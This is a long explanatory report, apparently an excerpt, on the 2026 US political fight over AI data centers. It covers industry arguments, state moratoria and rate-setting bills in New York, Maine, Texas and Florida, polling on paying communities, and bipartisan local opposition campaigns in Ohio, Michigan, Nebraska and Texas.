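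The investor Gavin Baker wrote the most detailed version of the industry's case, and Jensen Huang, whose company Nvidia sells most of the chips, promoted it. Baker argued that:

- closed-loop cooling, which reuses the same water, can sharply cut the use of fresh water
- property taxes can outweigh the sales-tax exemptions that critics attack
- construction creates demand for electricians, plumbers, welders and other trades
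- special tariffs can make data centers pay for the power plants and grid capacity they need
- gas, renewables and batteries can meet demand now, with a later move toward solar and storage
- struggling towns can share in the AI boom

Both men profit from the build-out, which doesn't make their points wrong. But several of the points describe things a well-run data center could do that not every developer does. Baker seemed to recognize this and wanted the water-saving systems to be required for new projects.

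Local officials respond most to the tax argument. Baker cites Quincy, Washington, where data centers make up more than half of the property-tax base. Port Washington's council was betting on similar revenue when it created its tax district, and governors have made the same bet on a larger scale. When Google announced a $40 billion investment in Texas in November 2025, Governor Greg Abbott called the state "the epicenter of AI development."

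Building trades unions perhaps have the most straightforward interest in building quickly. National leaders told Levy that membership was growing faster than they had ever seen, and technology companies are putting millions into training programs. Union members lobby Congress and statehouses, and they answer complaints at crowded council meetings, which company executives rarely do. A common objection is that most of the jobs end when construction does. That matters less to electricians who can move to the next site than to towns that hoped for permanent employers.

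Union leaders outside the building trades can be more ambivalent. Mike Gage, president of the Nebraska State AFL-CIO, a federation of unions, worried that AI was replacing some workers but still saw "a very big opportunity for some small communities." Heather McKenzie, who works in labor relations in Lincoln, also cited a local benefit rather than competition with China. She hoped data centers would slow the departure of skilled young Nebraskans.

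### What construction has added to the economy

Supporters also argue that data centers are sustaining the national economy. Gioino (2026), in *Trump calls data center opponents 'backwards and poor'*, largely accepted this. She cited the research group Epoch AI's estimate that investment in AI computing infrastructure reached about 1.4 percent of gross domestic product (GDP) in the first quarter of 2026, up from 0.7 percent a year earlier. She also cited a Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis finding that information-processing equipment accounted for 39 percent of GDP growth through the third quarter of 2025, a bigger share than during the dot-com boom.

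Both figures measure spending, which can be much larger than the amount it adds to the American economy. GDP measures what a country produces, so when a company buys a foreign-made server, statisticians add the purchase to investment and then subtract it as an import. A new data center therefore adds less to GDP when more of its equipment comes from abroad.

Epoch's numbers imply that investment rose by 0.7 percent of GDP in a year. If half of the increase went to imports, for example, only 0.35 percent would count toward GDP. Spending on construction wages and American-made equipment would still count in full.

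The argument about China depends on what AI will be able to do, so the size of the boost from construction has little bearing on it.

### Why supporters think the public disagrees

Supporters who believe data centers make towns rich have offered several explanations for why so many towns refuse them. Trump attributed the refusals to poor salesmanship, saying the industry could "use a little public relations help." McKenzie thought people reacted badly "because it's being sprung on them." Matt Garman, head of Amazon's cloud business, blamed "misinformation" and promised more than $1 billion over five years for towns with data centers, TechSpot reported.

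Some House Republicans blamed China for the opposition to data centers. In June 2026 the Energy and Commerce Committee accused Beijing of being behind a campaign against American data centers, and Ways and Means Committee chair Jason Smith accused it of funding nonprofit groups. Trump did not back them up, according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump denies China is funding data center opposition movement in US*. Foreign accounts may well amplify the issue online, but that would hardly explain the turnout at county zoning hearings.

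Another explanation is that people dislike AI itself. The polling firm Public First made this case in *The opposition to data centers* (2026), a set of slides hosted by the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a technology policy think tank. The firm found that people who thought AI was bad for society were considerably more opposed to data centers, and concluded that NIMBYism, the "not in my backyard" objection to any large project nearby, could not explain the opposition on its own. If that is right, quieter fans and better cooling will win over only some opponents. But Public First also found that people worried most about the use of resources, and that water mattered more to them than permanent jobs when they chose what kind of data center to allow.

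Opponents reply that their concerns are real. Dawn Vogel, a Republican supervisor who backed a local moratorium, said the question was the best use of land and natural resources, and that without water to drink "you don't have humans to use the data," according to TechRadar's *69% of Americans oppose local AI data centers in 2026 poll*. Others say they got too little information, rather than the wrong information. In southern New Mexico, Oracle and OpenAI are building a $165 billion complex called Project Jupiter during a severe drought. "We didn't get enough information," said Samantha Barncastle Salopek, a water lawyer running for the county commission as a Republican. An environmental group claimed that the state had skipped legally required public notices before approving wells for the project. In August, the state's supreme court halted use of water from a new well while the case continued.

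Even Abbott, who by then was under attack over data centers himself, agreed with the critics on this point. He said the developers had failed to work with state and local officials and had "basically dug their own grave."

### Republicans who kept their distance

Trump's position created a problem for Republican candidates, because a July Fox News poll found that 60 percent of Republican voters opposed a data center in their area. In early August Trump seemed to give candidates permission to disagree with him when he said, "If a Republican's against the data center, that's OK with me," according to the Washington Examiner's *Trump says communities that don't build data centers will be 'backwards and poor'* (2026). But he called Abbott's turn toward tougher rules "a mistake," and the August 31 post insulted the voters these candidates needed. When asked about Trump's support for data centers,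 Abbott's office said that "Texans must come first."

Democrats quickly used the president's words against Republicans. In Nevada, Aaron Ford, the Democratic candidate for governor, tied Trump's remark about mayors to the Republican incumbent, Joe Lombardo, and described the two men as "in lockstep on data centers."

Some Republicans took up the opposition to data centers. Chuck Gray, Wyoming's secretary of state, pledged during his run for Congress to halt data center construction and told Silicon Valley to build its "liberal empire" somewhere else. In Pennsylvania, Stacy Garrity's first television ad attacked Governor Josh Shapiro, a Democrat, over an Amazon deal. Representative Rob Bresnahan, from a competitive district in the state, introduced a bill to limit companies' ability to sue towns that reject data centers.

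Tom Tiffany's campaign for governor of Wisconsin was less consistent with his record. Tiffany, whom Trump endorsed, had voted for the SPEED Act in December and called data centers "exciting new technology" in January, but in August he ran an ad calling his opponent "Data Center David Crowley." Crowley accused him of running away from his votes. Neither man supported a moratorium. Republicans who distanced themselves from Trump often did so in this way, changing their tone and how much say they would give towns while still supporting the build-out.

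The party's Senate campaign committee described the problem most bluntly in an August memo about Jon Husted of Ohio, calling data centers "the anchor hanging around Husted's neck." Husted had promoted data centers early on, and by 2026 he was sponsoring a bill to make them cover the electricity and water costs they add. The committee suggested that voters might turn away from Democrats who wanted to stop construction altogether, and toward a Republican who would allow a data center only if the community approved it in a local vote and it paid for its own power and water. The memo did not recommend Trump's argument as a solution.

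## The argument for building only on conditions

The Republican memo advised Husted to take the position that a data center should pay its own way and have its neighbors' agreement, which is close to what many Democrats want. People in this middle position accept that data centers will be built and that some towns want them, but they expect companies to cover the costs they create, meet environmental standards and leave the neighbors better off. *What's in It for Me*, from the center-left think tank Third Way, concluded that Americans want host communities to get substantial benefits without bearing the costs, and that they trust neither technology companies nor government to protect their interests. That distrust is a reason to put the conditions into law instead of relying on promises.

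### How each condition would work

Utilities sort customers into classes, such as households and factories, and regulators approve rates for each class. When a utility expands the grid for a data center, other customers can end up paying part of the cost. A large-load tariff, such as the one for We Energies in Wisconsin, puts the biggest users in their own class and charges that class the cost of serving it. New Jersey enacted a separate rate-setting process for data centers in July, according to an advocacy release, readMedia's *Governor Hochul* (2026).

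The New York State Senate's *Responsible Data Center Development Act* (2026), or S10642, which the legislature passed in June, sets especially detailed conditions. It would create separate electricity, gas and water rate classes for data centers of 20 megawatts or more. The data centers in each class would pay all the costs of serving them, including grid upgrades and the utility's profit on those upgrades. A yearly adjustment would also charge them for any rise they cause in the market price of power, which is harder to work out because regulators would have to estimate what the price would have been without them. The state could also demand a bond or letter of credit to protect other customers if a data center closed early and left the utility with equipment nobody needed. Utilities would have until June 2030 to put the new rates fully in place.

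Some proposals would make companies supply the power themselves. Trump's Ratepayer Protection Pledge is voluntary, and 56 percent of voters supported it in a poll by the Rainey Center, a policy group. But 61 percent wanted Congress to make it binding, and only 15 percent thought a voluntary commitment was enough. In January, two House Democrats introduced bills that would force data centers to generate their own electricity, meet steep renewable targets and report their water use, according to *Democrats target data centers’ energy, water use* (Portuondo, 2026). The New York bill would let companies buy their power, but data centers of 5 megawatts or more would have to get a third of it from renewable sources from 2030, two thirds from 2035 and 90 percent from 2040. Texas has had a looser rule since 2025. Users of 75 megawatts or more must make disclosures and accept cuts in their supply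 under certain conditions, according to a summary by the law firm Troutman Pepper Locke.

Proposed "water limits" often don't cap how much water a data center can use. The New York bill would instead make companies pay for measures, such as closed-loop cooling, that regulators consider necessary to prevent shortages and strain on sewers. A federal bill from Representative Lauren Underwood, an Illinois Democrat, would require developers to give state and local governments information about energy and water use, according to KANW's *US Rep. Vasquez backs 2 federal data center bills* (2026). Disclosure doesn't save water by itself, but towns can use the information in negotiations.

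States can also stop granting tax abatements. Maine Governor Janet Mills signed a law in April that bars data centers from the state's business tax incentives, according to her office's *Governor Mills Announces Decision on LD 307*. In June, Texas Governor Greg Abbott asked lawmakers to repeal the state's sales tax exemptions for data centers, according to Fox 4's *Texas Gov. Abbott calls for regulations on data centers, contrasting previous stance*. A state that does this alone may lose projects to the many that still offer exemptions.

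Representative Rob Bresnahan, the Pennsylvania Republican who wants to limit companies' lawsuits against towns, has a bill called the Local Control Protection Act. Under it, developers would lose federal tax incentives unless they filed a legally binding community benefit agreement, according to Axios' *Congress wants in on the data center backlash* (2026). In these agreements, a developer promises a community specific benefits, such as local hiring or money for roads. The community has to bargain for those benefits, and a small township may bargain badly against a company with far more lawyers. The New York bill would reduce that problem by requiring the benefits by law. Large data centers would pay for heat pumps, solar panels and home batteries for residents, and for projects such as broadband, drinking water systems and noise reduction. Host communities would state their preferences,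 and regulators would set the amounts and give priority to poorer households.

### What New York, Maine, Texas and Florida did

| Measure | Data centers covered | What it halts | When the halt ends | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York, Executive Order 62 | 50 megawatts or more | Many state environmental permits | When the state completes an environmental study | In force |
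| New York, S10642 | 20 megawatts or more | State environmental permits | One year after the bill becomes law | Passed, awaiting the governor |
| Maine, LD 307 | 20 megawatts or more | State and municipal permits | November 1, 2027 | Vetoed |
| Texas directive | Those seeking a grid connection | Approvals to connect | When the state completes an audit | Lifted in November |
| Florida, SB 484 | Large data centers | Nothing | No halt | Law since May |

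#### New York

The pause that Governor Kathy Hochul ordered on July 14 has no fixed end date, though news reports often describe it as lasting one year. It lasts until the state's Department of Public Service completes an environmental study, and Hochul set no deadline for that study, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Key Takeaways from New York Data Center Permitting Pause* (2026). The order applies to the Department of Environmental Conservation's discretionary permits, which require officials to use their judgment. It does not affect local permits, so a project that needs no discretionary state permit can still go ahead. It also exempts applications that the department had judged complete before July 14. Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026) advises clients to consider whether they could restructure a project to stay below 50 megawatts.

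While the pause lasts, state agencies are supposed to work out conditions. Hochul gave the economic development agency 60 days to publish a framework for community investment, covering local funds, infrastructure, wages and hiring. Regulators are also considering a fund for grid improvements that data centers would pay into up front. By February 12, 2027, they must publish a proposal on connecting large users to the grid. Hochul plans legislation on tax incentives and grid costs for the session that starts in January.

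The legislature had already passed S10642 by 44–16 in the Senate and 102–39 in the Assembly, according to Best Law Firms' *New York State Legislature Passes First-in-the-Nation Data Center Moratorium*. The bill is stronger than the order in most ways. It covers smaller data centers and routine permits as well as discretionary ones, and it sets rules on rates, renewable power and benefits, which the order mostly leaves to agencies to study or design. Its halt could be shorter, though. The state could resume issuing permits after a year, six months before the due date of the final environmental report meant to inform them. The bill would also exempt data centers already under construction. On December 2 it was still on its way to Hochul, and its Senate sponsor, Kristen Gonzalez, spoke at a rally that day, according to Dalban (2026), in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium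 Doesn’t Go Far Enough*.

#### Maine

Mills vetoed LD 307 on April 24 even though she thought a moratorium was "appropriate." She objected to the bill's effect on Jay, a town that lost its paper mill in 2023 and had worked for two years on a $550 million data center for the site. In her veto message (Office of the Maine Governor, 2026), she said the project would bring more than 800 construction jobs, at least 100 permanent jobs and substantial property tax revenue. The town, the county commissioners and the regional chamber of commerce had asked for an exemption, and Mills wrote that she would have signed the bill if it had included one.

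The case is awkward for supporters of local control because the bill would have stopped municipal permits as well as state ones, so Jay could not have approved the project even with every resident in favor. Seth Berry of Our Power, which campaigned for the bill, called the concern about Jay "a pretext and a poor excuse," according to Route Fifty's *Maine governor vetoes landmark data center ban* (2026). Bloomberg Government's *Maine Governor Mills Vetoes Statewide Data Center Moratorium* (2026) noted that the bill's supporters were well short of the two-thirds majority needed to override the veto. Mills said she would create a commission by executive order to do the planning that the bill had assigned to a new council.

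#### Texas

In an August 3 letter, Abbott ordered the state's utility commission and its main grid operator, ERCOT, to audit every data center seeking a grid connection before approving any more. Foley & Lardner's *Governor Abbott Pauses Texas Data Center Interconnections* (2026) put requests for new power at 474 gigawatts, about 90 percent of it for data centers. That is more than 300 times the demand of the Port Washington campus, and much of it is probably speculative. Developers had to disclose their water use, cooling technology, tax breaks and owners, according to E&E News' *Texas governor puts data center grid approvals on hold*.

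Governor Abbott's directive did not ban construction, and it exempted data centers that brought their own power. Sid Miller, the state's Republican agriculture commissioner, called it "all hat and no cattle" and wanted laws instead, TechSpot reported. A governor can also easily undo a directive, as Abbott did when he lifted the pause after the election. Texas counties had little power to impose their own limits. Hill County adopted a moratorium in May and rescinded it a month later after a developer sued for $100 million, according to The Texas Tribune.

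#### Florida

Florida never paused data center development. Of these measures, the law DeSantis signed there comes closest to the middle position because it combines large-load tariffs and water protections with a local veto. Under a similar law, a willing town such as Jay could still build a data center.

### The FAIR Data Act

Representatives Josh Riley, a New York Democrat, and Jeff Van Drew, a New Jersey Republican, introduced a federal bill, the FAIR Data Act, to make technology companies pay for the grid upgrades their data centers need, according to Riley's office. The bill would apply to data centers with a peak demand above 75 megawatts and protect households and small businesses from the costs of serving them.

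The bill would work partly through the states. According to PolicyRisk's *FAIR Data Act*, it would require state regulators to begin considering the new standard, backed by deadlines, reporting rules and conditions on funding. A duty to consider a standard is weaker than a duty to adopt it, so the bill's effect would depend heavily on the funding conditions. The protection also covers costs at state-regulated, investor-owned utilities, so customers of member-owned rural electric cooperatives might benefit less, even though most planned data centers are in rural areas. The bill had not advanced beyond its introduction when PolicyRisk summarized it.

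### Pauses to write rules and pauses to stop building

Supporters of conditions can also support a moratorium meant to give officials time to write them. The New York Public Interest Research Group (NYPIRG) defended S10642 on these grounds, calling it "prudent to pause to assess what's at stake." Maine's bill had the same purpose, with a report due in February 2027 and permits resuming nine months later.

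The halt in Sanders's federal bill, by contrast, would end only if Congress passed a long list of laws, which it might never do. S&P Global (2026) thought the bill's broad scope and vague plan suggested "theatrics." Some of the bill's supporters may sincerely want those laws, but a company could not meet the bill's conditions by designing a better data center.

Hochul's order is harder to classify. She meant it to produce rules, and agencies have begun work on them, but the environmental study has no deadline, so the order could stop larger projects for years. A developer deciding whether to keep an option on land in New York has to treat the order as indefinite.

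### Does payment win consent?

On October 21 Trump wrote that companies could make data centers popular by paying communities or their residents a "dividend." Heatmap News' *Data Center Developers Can't Pay People Enough to Accept Them* (2026) reported that the Bitcoin Policy Institute, a think tank, had promoted the idea earlier, modeling it on the checks Alaskans get from the state's oil and mineral wealth. In Hazle Township, Pennsylvania, the developer NorthPoint offered residents $10,000 each in cash to accept an Amazon-linked data center. Residents compared the offer to a bribe.

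Heatmap had asked 2,500 registered voters about such payments in early to mid-October. Respondents could name a one-time sum for which they would accept a data center near them or say that no amount would be enough. A majority refused any amount. Among the rest, the median was about $10,000, and the average was $146,000 because some people entered the maximum of $999,999. NorthPoint's offer would have satisfied only about a quarter of all respondents, and some of that quarter presumably didn't mind a data center anyway. Heatmap also took the Republicans' losses in November as a sign that the dividend had failed. The losses are weaker evidence, since Trump's post came 13 days before the election and voters had many other reasons to reject his party.

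An earlier survey, the *Data Center Opinion Project* (2026) from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, was more encouraging for developers. In June, researchers surveyed more than 3,200 adults, of whom 2,642 opposed a local data center or had no opinion. They asked these 2,642 people to imagine a company negotiating with their local government over a one-time tax rebate for every resident, and to say how large a rebate would lead them to support the project. The median answer was $10,000, although 22 percent said it would take more than $1 million. The median was $10,000 for households earning under $75,000 a year and $50,000 for those earning over $150,000.

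Taken at face value, these answers imply that a $10,000 rebate would raise total support to nearly 60 percent. That is hard to reconcile with Heatmap's finding that a majority would refuse any sum. The wording may explain some of the difference, because a tax rebate negotiated by a local government sounds less like a bribe than cash from a developer. Opinion may also have hardened between June and October. Both surveys asked hypothetical questions, and the actual reaction in Hazle Township looks more like Heatmap's result.

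Even if rebates worked, only the largest projects could easily afford them. The institute estimated that paying $10,000 to everyone in a median-sized county would cost $240 million. That is less than 2 percent of the Port Washington campus's cost but 44 percent of the Jay project's cost.

Preventing increases in energy bills may be a cheaper way to keep the support that data centers already have. In a poll described in E&E News' *What do people know about data centers*, support for a local data center halved when respondents considered a $10 increase in their monthly energy bills. A payment of $10,000 would cover that increase for 83 years, but people don't seem to compare the two that way.

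Companies could also spend the money on the community. National results in Knowles's *Polling shows American voters divided but open to data center growth* (2026) suggest that jobs and local investment can build support. The *Data Center Opinion Monitor* (2026), from the University of Virginia's National Security Institute, tested different investments in an experiment that randomly assigned respondents to four conditions and measured their opinions before and after. This is a better method than asking people what they would accept, because it can detect whether an offer changes anyone's mind.

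Another of the institute's experiments suggests a limit to how much support any local benefit can win. Researchers compared reactions to data centers, warehouses, nuclear plants and landfills, and concluded that people judged the other facilities on their own merits but judged data centers by their views of the AI industry. Stephen Ansolabehere, who designed a survey of 1,000 Americans in November 2025, had found instead that people judged data centers like other big industrial projects, "as a mix of benefits and burdens," according to *On data centers, local vibes matter more than electricity prices*, from Harvard's Salata Institute. They may both have been right at the time of their research, since the Virginia researchers reported that support for a local data center had fallen from a little under half to about 20 percent in the six months before June.

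### The objection from supporters of a moratorium

NY Renews (2026), a coalition that supported the New York bill, made the usual complaints about water, pollution, jobs and utility bills, and added that data centers do little for working people. Someone who accepts these complaints will see a benefit agreement as a small payment for a large harm, and no electricity tariff can compensate a worker whom AI replaces. Supporters of conditions can answer the complaints about utility bills, water and pollution by making the rules stricter. They can answer the complaint about jobs only by saying that the same AI models would probably run somewhere else.

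Moratorium supporters also object that conditions will come too late. After the Maine veto, one of them complained that the next governor would have to rein in data centers "after they've arrived," Route Fifty reported. This objection is weaker where conditions can apply to existing data centers. New York's proposed rate classes would cover them, and their operators would have two years to meet new efficiency goals. But no later rule can turn a built campus back into farmland, so a town that cares most about farmland has good reason to want the moratorium first. In Jay, by contrast, the developers planned to reuse the mill's buildings, water system and electrical equipment, and Mills argued that this would avoid the harms the moratorium was meant to prevent.

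## How opponents from both parties work together locally

Shared opposition to data centers is common, but Republicans and Democrats can oppose the same project without working together. In Hanover County, Virginia, where hundreds of residents have protested, the organizer Jennifer Corpus called data centers "a unifying issue" (Shivaram 2026, NPR). An Indiana campaigner named Olson told Fortune (2025) that people in red, blue, rural and suburban areas were all calling his group for help. Both were describing shared opposition. A cross-partisan coalition also requires people from different parties to act together for a common demand. Signs of one include leaders from both parties, pooled money or labor, and an understanding that members will set aside their other disagreements.

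### Conserve Ohio

Conserve Ohio, a volunteer campaign for a state constitutional ban on large data centers, grew out of smaller efforts in Brown and Adams counties, in the state's rural southwest. In January 2026, residents went to a village council meeting in Mount Orab to ask why houses were being torn down. The mayor and council said they had signed nondisclosure agreements and couldn't explain. According to Salon's *Everyday Americans are fighting to take down data centers* (2026), several residents then searched deeds, filed records requests and concluded that a company probably wanted about 1,000 acres for a hyperscale data center. They warned others in local Facebook groups.

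Two lawyers, Nick Owens and Austin Baurichter, began drafting an Ohio amendment in March that would ban new data centers that need more than 25 megawatts. WOUB, an Ohio public broadcaster, reported that volunteers from Adams County for Responsible Development helped collect the first signatures over eight days. After a state board cleared the petition in April, the campaign had about three months to gather more than 413,000 valid signatures for the November ballot, according to WYSU's *A proposed big data center ban in Ohio clears hurdle* (2026).

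The signatures must also come from at least 44 of Ohio's 88 counties, with a minimum number from each. Most Ohio counties vote Republican, so a petition can't qualify on signatures from Columbus and Cleveland alone. This gave Conserve Ohio a practical reason to recruit across party lines.

By July the effort had more than 1,000 volunteers, with nearly 100 team leaders covering 70 counties. It had raised thousands of dollars for printing and signs, and team leaders often used their own resources. Salon called it "entirely bipartisan," with Trump supporters and young socialists on the same side. This is fairly good evidence that people from both parties shared the work, but weaker evidence that they led it together, since Salon did not give any leader's party. Jessica Baker, a co-founder, told Axios that "there are no party lines" (*Ohio data center debate heats up*, 2026). She also spoke at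 a monthly meeting of the Clermont County Democratic Party.

The volunteers' reasons vary widely. Karley Baurichter, a writer who manages the campaign's internal communications, worries about surveillance and, as an artist, about AI. She also resents that a developer calls its site Buck Canyon when people born there know it as Carter's Holler. Jessica Winchell, who leads the petition in Portage County in northeast Ohio, grew up on a farm. In Kent State NewsLab's *Some Ohioans want a constitutional amendment limiting data center development*, she said she hated to see the rural landscape ruined. Volunteers can disagree about Trump or the climate as long as they agree on the amendment's 25-megawatt limit. Opponents who testified at the Ohio Statehouse in June differed over fracking and climate change but all asked the state to slow down, according to Ground News' *The Data Center Battle Continues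 at the Ohio Statehouse*.

Conserve Ohio gave up on the 2026 ballot that summer and aimed for 2027. By July 8 it had about 105,000 of the 413,000 signatures it needed, and at that pace it would have enough in about April 2027. Some of those signatures will prove invalid, though, and the requirement is about to rise because it equals 10 percent of the votes cast in the latest governor's race, and turnout in November set a record. *2026 vote will impact potential ballot issue to ban big data centers* (Kasler, 2026) describes this as a challenge for the group. Volunteers had more success in individual towns, where all ten charter amendments that Conserve Ohio supported passed on November 3, according to *Data Centers Were on the Ballot Across the US, and They Lost* (Ruddock, 2026).

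### Unlikely partners in Michigan

Ryan Wagner, who founded a hunters' club in northern Michigan, used to think of himself as a strong MAGA supporter. When preparations for a data center began in his small town, Kalkaska, he teamed up with Seth Bernard, a left-leaning musician and environmental activist. According to *Opposition to Data Centers*, Tavernise's article for The New York Times, both men worried about the river where Wagner fishes and, as fathers, about AI chatbots. They also faulted Michigan Democrats for giving data center companies tax breaks and Trump for opposing state regulation of AI. This probably made the partnership easier, since neither man had to defend his own side. Wagner has also worked with Mitch Distin, a biologist and a Democrat, who appeared with him at a rally in nearby Traverse City.

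Paula Caltrider and Rita Leolani Vogel, of Mason, Michigan, near Lansing, teamed up against an ordinance that they said favored data centers. Town leaders said they were simply trying to regulate data centers. Caltrider voted for Trump and runs a Facebook page called Michigan for Jesus. Vogel, a former city council member, never supported him. Caltrider had blocked Vogel on Facebook after a dispute that began with a drag brunch at a brewery, but Vogel said they laugh about it now.

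Beyond such pairs, Republicans and Democrats in Michigan plan strategy together in Signal chats and on Facebook. Residents gather signatures, obtain government documents and raise money for lawyers. Michael Bommarito, a former tech worker, published a handbook called "How to Fight a Data Center." By one count, at least 50 Michigan towns have passed some kind of pause on data centers. Tavernise did not report an outcome in Kalkaska or Mason or link any of the pauses to a particular alliance, so the pauses are better evidence of how widespread the opposition is than of what these partnerships achieved.

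### Farmers and the Sierra Club in Nebraska

The alliance in Murdock, a Nebraska village of about 275 people, was looser. Conservative farmers and the state chapter of the Sierra Club, an environmental group, filled the firehouse in the summer of 2026 to say that data center development was moving too fast. Labor leaders argued against them. Weissert and Montoya Bryan described the opponents making common cause at a meeting, without a joint committee or shared fund.

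The two groups could agree because neither asked for much. Judy Stroy, a fifth-generation farmer, was alarmed at how much farmland was disappearing each year. Ken Winston, the Sierra Club's attorney, accepted that data centers were "going to happen somewhere" and wanted communities to be able to refuse them. Officials in Cass County, which includes Murdock, approved a 12-month moratorium, which might delay Tenaska, an energy company that has considered taking options on more than 1,300 acres there. It is unclear how much the alliance contributed to the moratorium.

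Stroy also acknowledged that an offer of $40,000 an acre "would be hard to turn down" when local land usually sells for about $10,000. If a few farmers accept such offers, a developer can get its site no matter how many of their neighbors keep coming to meetings.

Murdock also divided unions and environmentalists, who are often on the same side. Union leaders usually back Democrats, as many environmentalists do, but here the unions wanted the construction jobs, while the Sierra Club joined conservative farmers in opposition.

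### Two candidates' parties on one platform in Texas

On June 11, 2026, Sid Miller, the Republican agriculture commissioner of Texas, and Clayton Tucker, the Democratic nominee for his job, spoke at a forum that the residents' group Matagorda County Against Data Centers hosted at the fairgrounds in Bay City. In March, the group had started a petition, *MAD* (2026), that asked readers to protect farmers, livestock and wildlife.

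Miller told The Texas Tribune that he had agreed to attend the forum before he knew Tucker was involved and was "not coming to be bipartisan." But their staffs coordinated on the event, and he said Tucker was "right on the issue." Tucker later toured data center events around the state, and Miller attended many of them (The Texas Tribune, 2026). They also joined protesters on the Capitol steps who wanted a special legislative session on data centers. Their joint appearances and common demand were closer to a coalition than Miller's description of the forum suggested.

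Tucker and Miller were far apart ideologically. Tucker is a former organizer for the left-wing group Our Revolution (Griscom, 2026, *A Young Populist Heats Up the Texas Agriculture Commissioner Race*). Miller had less to lose by working with Tucker than a Republican still facing a general election, because he had already lost his primary to Nate Sheets, whom Governor Greg Abbott had endorsed. Sheets attacked Miller for touring the state with "my communist opponent" and "sullying his Republican legacy" (Turcios, 2026, *Sid Miller To Appear With Democratic Candidate At Data Center Forum*). Tucker won the office in November.

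The campaign had less effect on the sites. Defenders of the Matagorda proposals said the data centers would need only 10 megawatts, well below the 75 at which the Texas grid operator classifies a data center as large, according to ABC13's *Two data centers proposed for Matagorda County, residents pushing back*. Conserve Ohio's amendment would allow a 10-megawatt data center. Baxtel's industry directory entry *Barrio* lists a two-acre site in Matagorda County as under construction.

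Texas law gives counties little power to refuse data centers. Robert Paterson, a land-use professor at the University of Texas, told The Texas Tribune (2026) that the state treats counties as "rural toddlers." In June, Hood County commissioners approved the Comanche Circle data center 3–1, without conditions and amid protests (Rivas Valenzuela, 2026, *Hood County approves Comanche Circle data center without conditions after contentious meeting*). Hill County replaced its moratorium with a checklist of requirements for developers (Goldenstein, 2026, *Texas county rescinds data center moratorium after lawsuit*).

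Pressure on state officials may work better. Diode Ventures attributed its July cancellation of an East Texas project to Governor Abbott's tougher stance on rural data centers (Huff, 2026, *Texas data center project pulled after facing community backlash*).

### Ballot measures and recalls before November

Port Washington's April ordinance on large tax districts applies no matter what a company plans to build, so people who dislike subsidies and people who dislike pollution could both support it without agreeing about AI. After the vote, Carri Prom of Great Lakes Neighbors United, the group behind the ordinance, presented it that way, saying "We are not against development" (Route Fifty, *Data centers hit the ballot this year*). City officials had reluctantly put the measure on the ballot and said they "largely agree" with the business groups that called it a dangerous precedent.

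The 66 percent who voted for the ordinance probably included people from both parties. This is weak evidence of a coalition, because people can vote the same way without working together.

In June, voters in Monterey Park, a city near Los Angeles, went much further and permanently banned data centers. The measure's stated aim was to "protect air quality, drinking water resources, and public health," according to Grist's *'Real, Actual Villains'* (2026). Monterey Park leans left, so supporters could make an openly environmental case and still win. The vote shows that a ballot measure can ban data centers, but it provides little evidence about whether the parties can cooperate.

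Conserve Ohio's volunteers adapted the statewide ban for their own towns and had about five local petitions under way by summer, according to Matter News' *Local Politics* (2026). Several local governments rejected petitions about data centers. Residents took three of these disputes to the Ohio Supreme Court and won all three, according to Hall (2026) of Ohio State University Extension.

In Trenton, five residents collected 336 valid signatures to add a ban to the city charter. The city said they needed 820, or 10 percent of registered voters. The court ruled that the 10 percent applied only to people who had voted in the last election, which reduced the requirement to 128. Trenton's ban would cover only the city, but a small group of neighbors can collect 128 signatures in a weekend, while a statewide petition needs thousands of times as many.

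The case from Ashville, a village south of Columbus, concerned a petition for a referendum on a resolution by the village council. The resolution approved the outline of a deal for two data centers and a gas power plant on village property. The council exempted them from its own moratorium and declared the resolution an emergency, which under the charter would have prevented a popular vote. The court found that the council had not given adequate reasons for declaring an emergency, and ordered the village to send the petition to election officials.

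Recalls have been harder to use. Port Washington's mayor stayed in office despite a recall attempt. Residents of Lubbock, Texas, threatened a recall at a tense meeting about a possible hyperscale project, The Texas Tribune reported. In Sidney, Ohio, residents found that the city charter had no recall procedure, so they collected 561 signatures to add one. The Ohio Supreme Court ordered the city clerk to accept that petition too, but adding the procedure would only allow residents to begin a recall.

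### Earlier campaigns against wind and solar farms

Some rural communities had fought large developments before data centers arrived. A letter published by Talking Points Memo, a liberal news site, describes this history in Michigan. Its writer spent more than two years attending township meetings for a book, initially to study resistance to wind and solar farms. Governor Gretchen Whitmer's clean energy plans needed a lot of open land, most of it in conservative areas. Farmers with large holdings gladly leased their fields to utilities for a steady income, while neighbors with smaller holdings got no lease payments and had to look at the turbines. Angry meetings and recall elections followed.

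Data center developers appeared in early 2025, after Michigan passed a new tax break. Large landowners and their neighbors split over data centers, as they had over wind and solar projects. Liberals and environmentalists, who had generally sided against the neighbors in those earlier fights, joined them this time.

The letter is one anonymous observer's account, but events in two Texas counties fit it. In July, Austin County's commissioners voted unanimously to pause AI data centers and battery storage, according to The Sealy News' *Austin County approves moratorium on AI data centers, battery storage* (2026). Large batteries store power for the grid, including solar and wind power for later use. In June, Tom Green County rejected a moratorium that would have gone further, stopping new data centers, batteries and power generation above 5 megawatts in part of the county, according to San Angelo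 LIVE!'s *Tom Green County Commissioners Reject Data Center Moratorium*. As described, that would cover most commercial solar and wind farms.

Environmentalists who help pass measures like these may also be blocking equipment they want built elsewhere. Their demand that data centers run mostly on renewable power, as New York's bill would require, could add to the conflict. The wind and solar farms would probably have to be built in rural counties, where some of the people who fought the data center would fight them as well. A Sierra Club chapter can avoid this problem by opposing only the data center, which may be one reason these alliances are narrow.

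Talking Points Memo partly explains these alliances by contrasting data centers with New York City's reservoirs. When the city flooded nearby farms and villages for the reservoirs more than a century ago, its residents wanted the water. Few people in cities are asking for data centers in the same way, so urban liberals have less reason to side with developers against rural residents.

### Outside groups, foreign money and threats

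Critics of Conserve Ohio have questioned whether it is really local. At a legislative hearing in June, Senator Brian Chavez, a Republican, asked a witness whether he had received money for his testimony, according to WYSU (2026). Austin Baurichter told the lawmakers, "We are not radicals backed by foreign interests." Hall noted that an early version of an Ohio bill would also have directed a commission to study reports of foreign propaganda against data centers.

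The available evidence favors the organizers, who have a small known budget and rely on unpaid signature gatherers. The Ohio Attorney General's *Prohibition of Construction of a Data Center* (2026), a letter to the petition committee, lists only addresses in small southwest Ohio communities. Some Republican legislators were suspicious, but Representative Adam Holmes, also a Republican, said after the hearing that the testimony "resonates."

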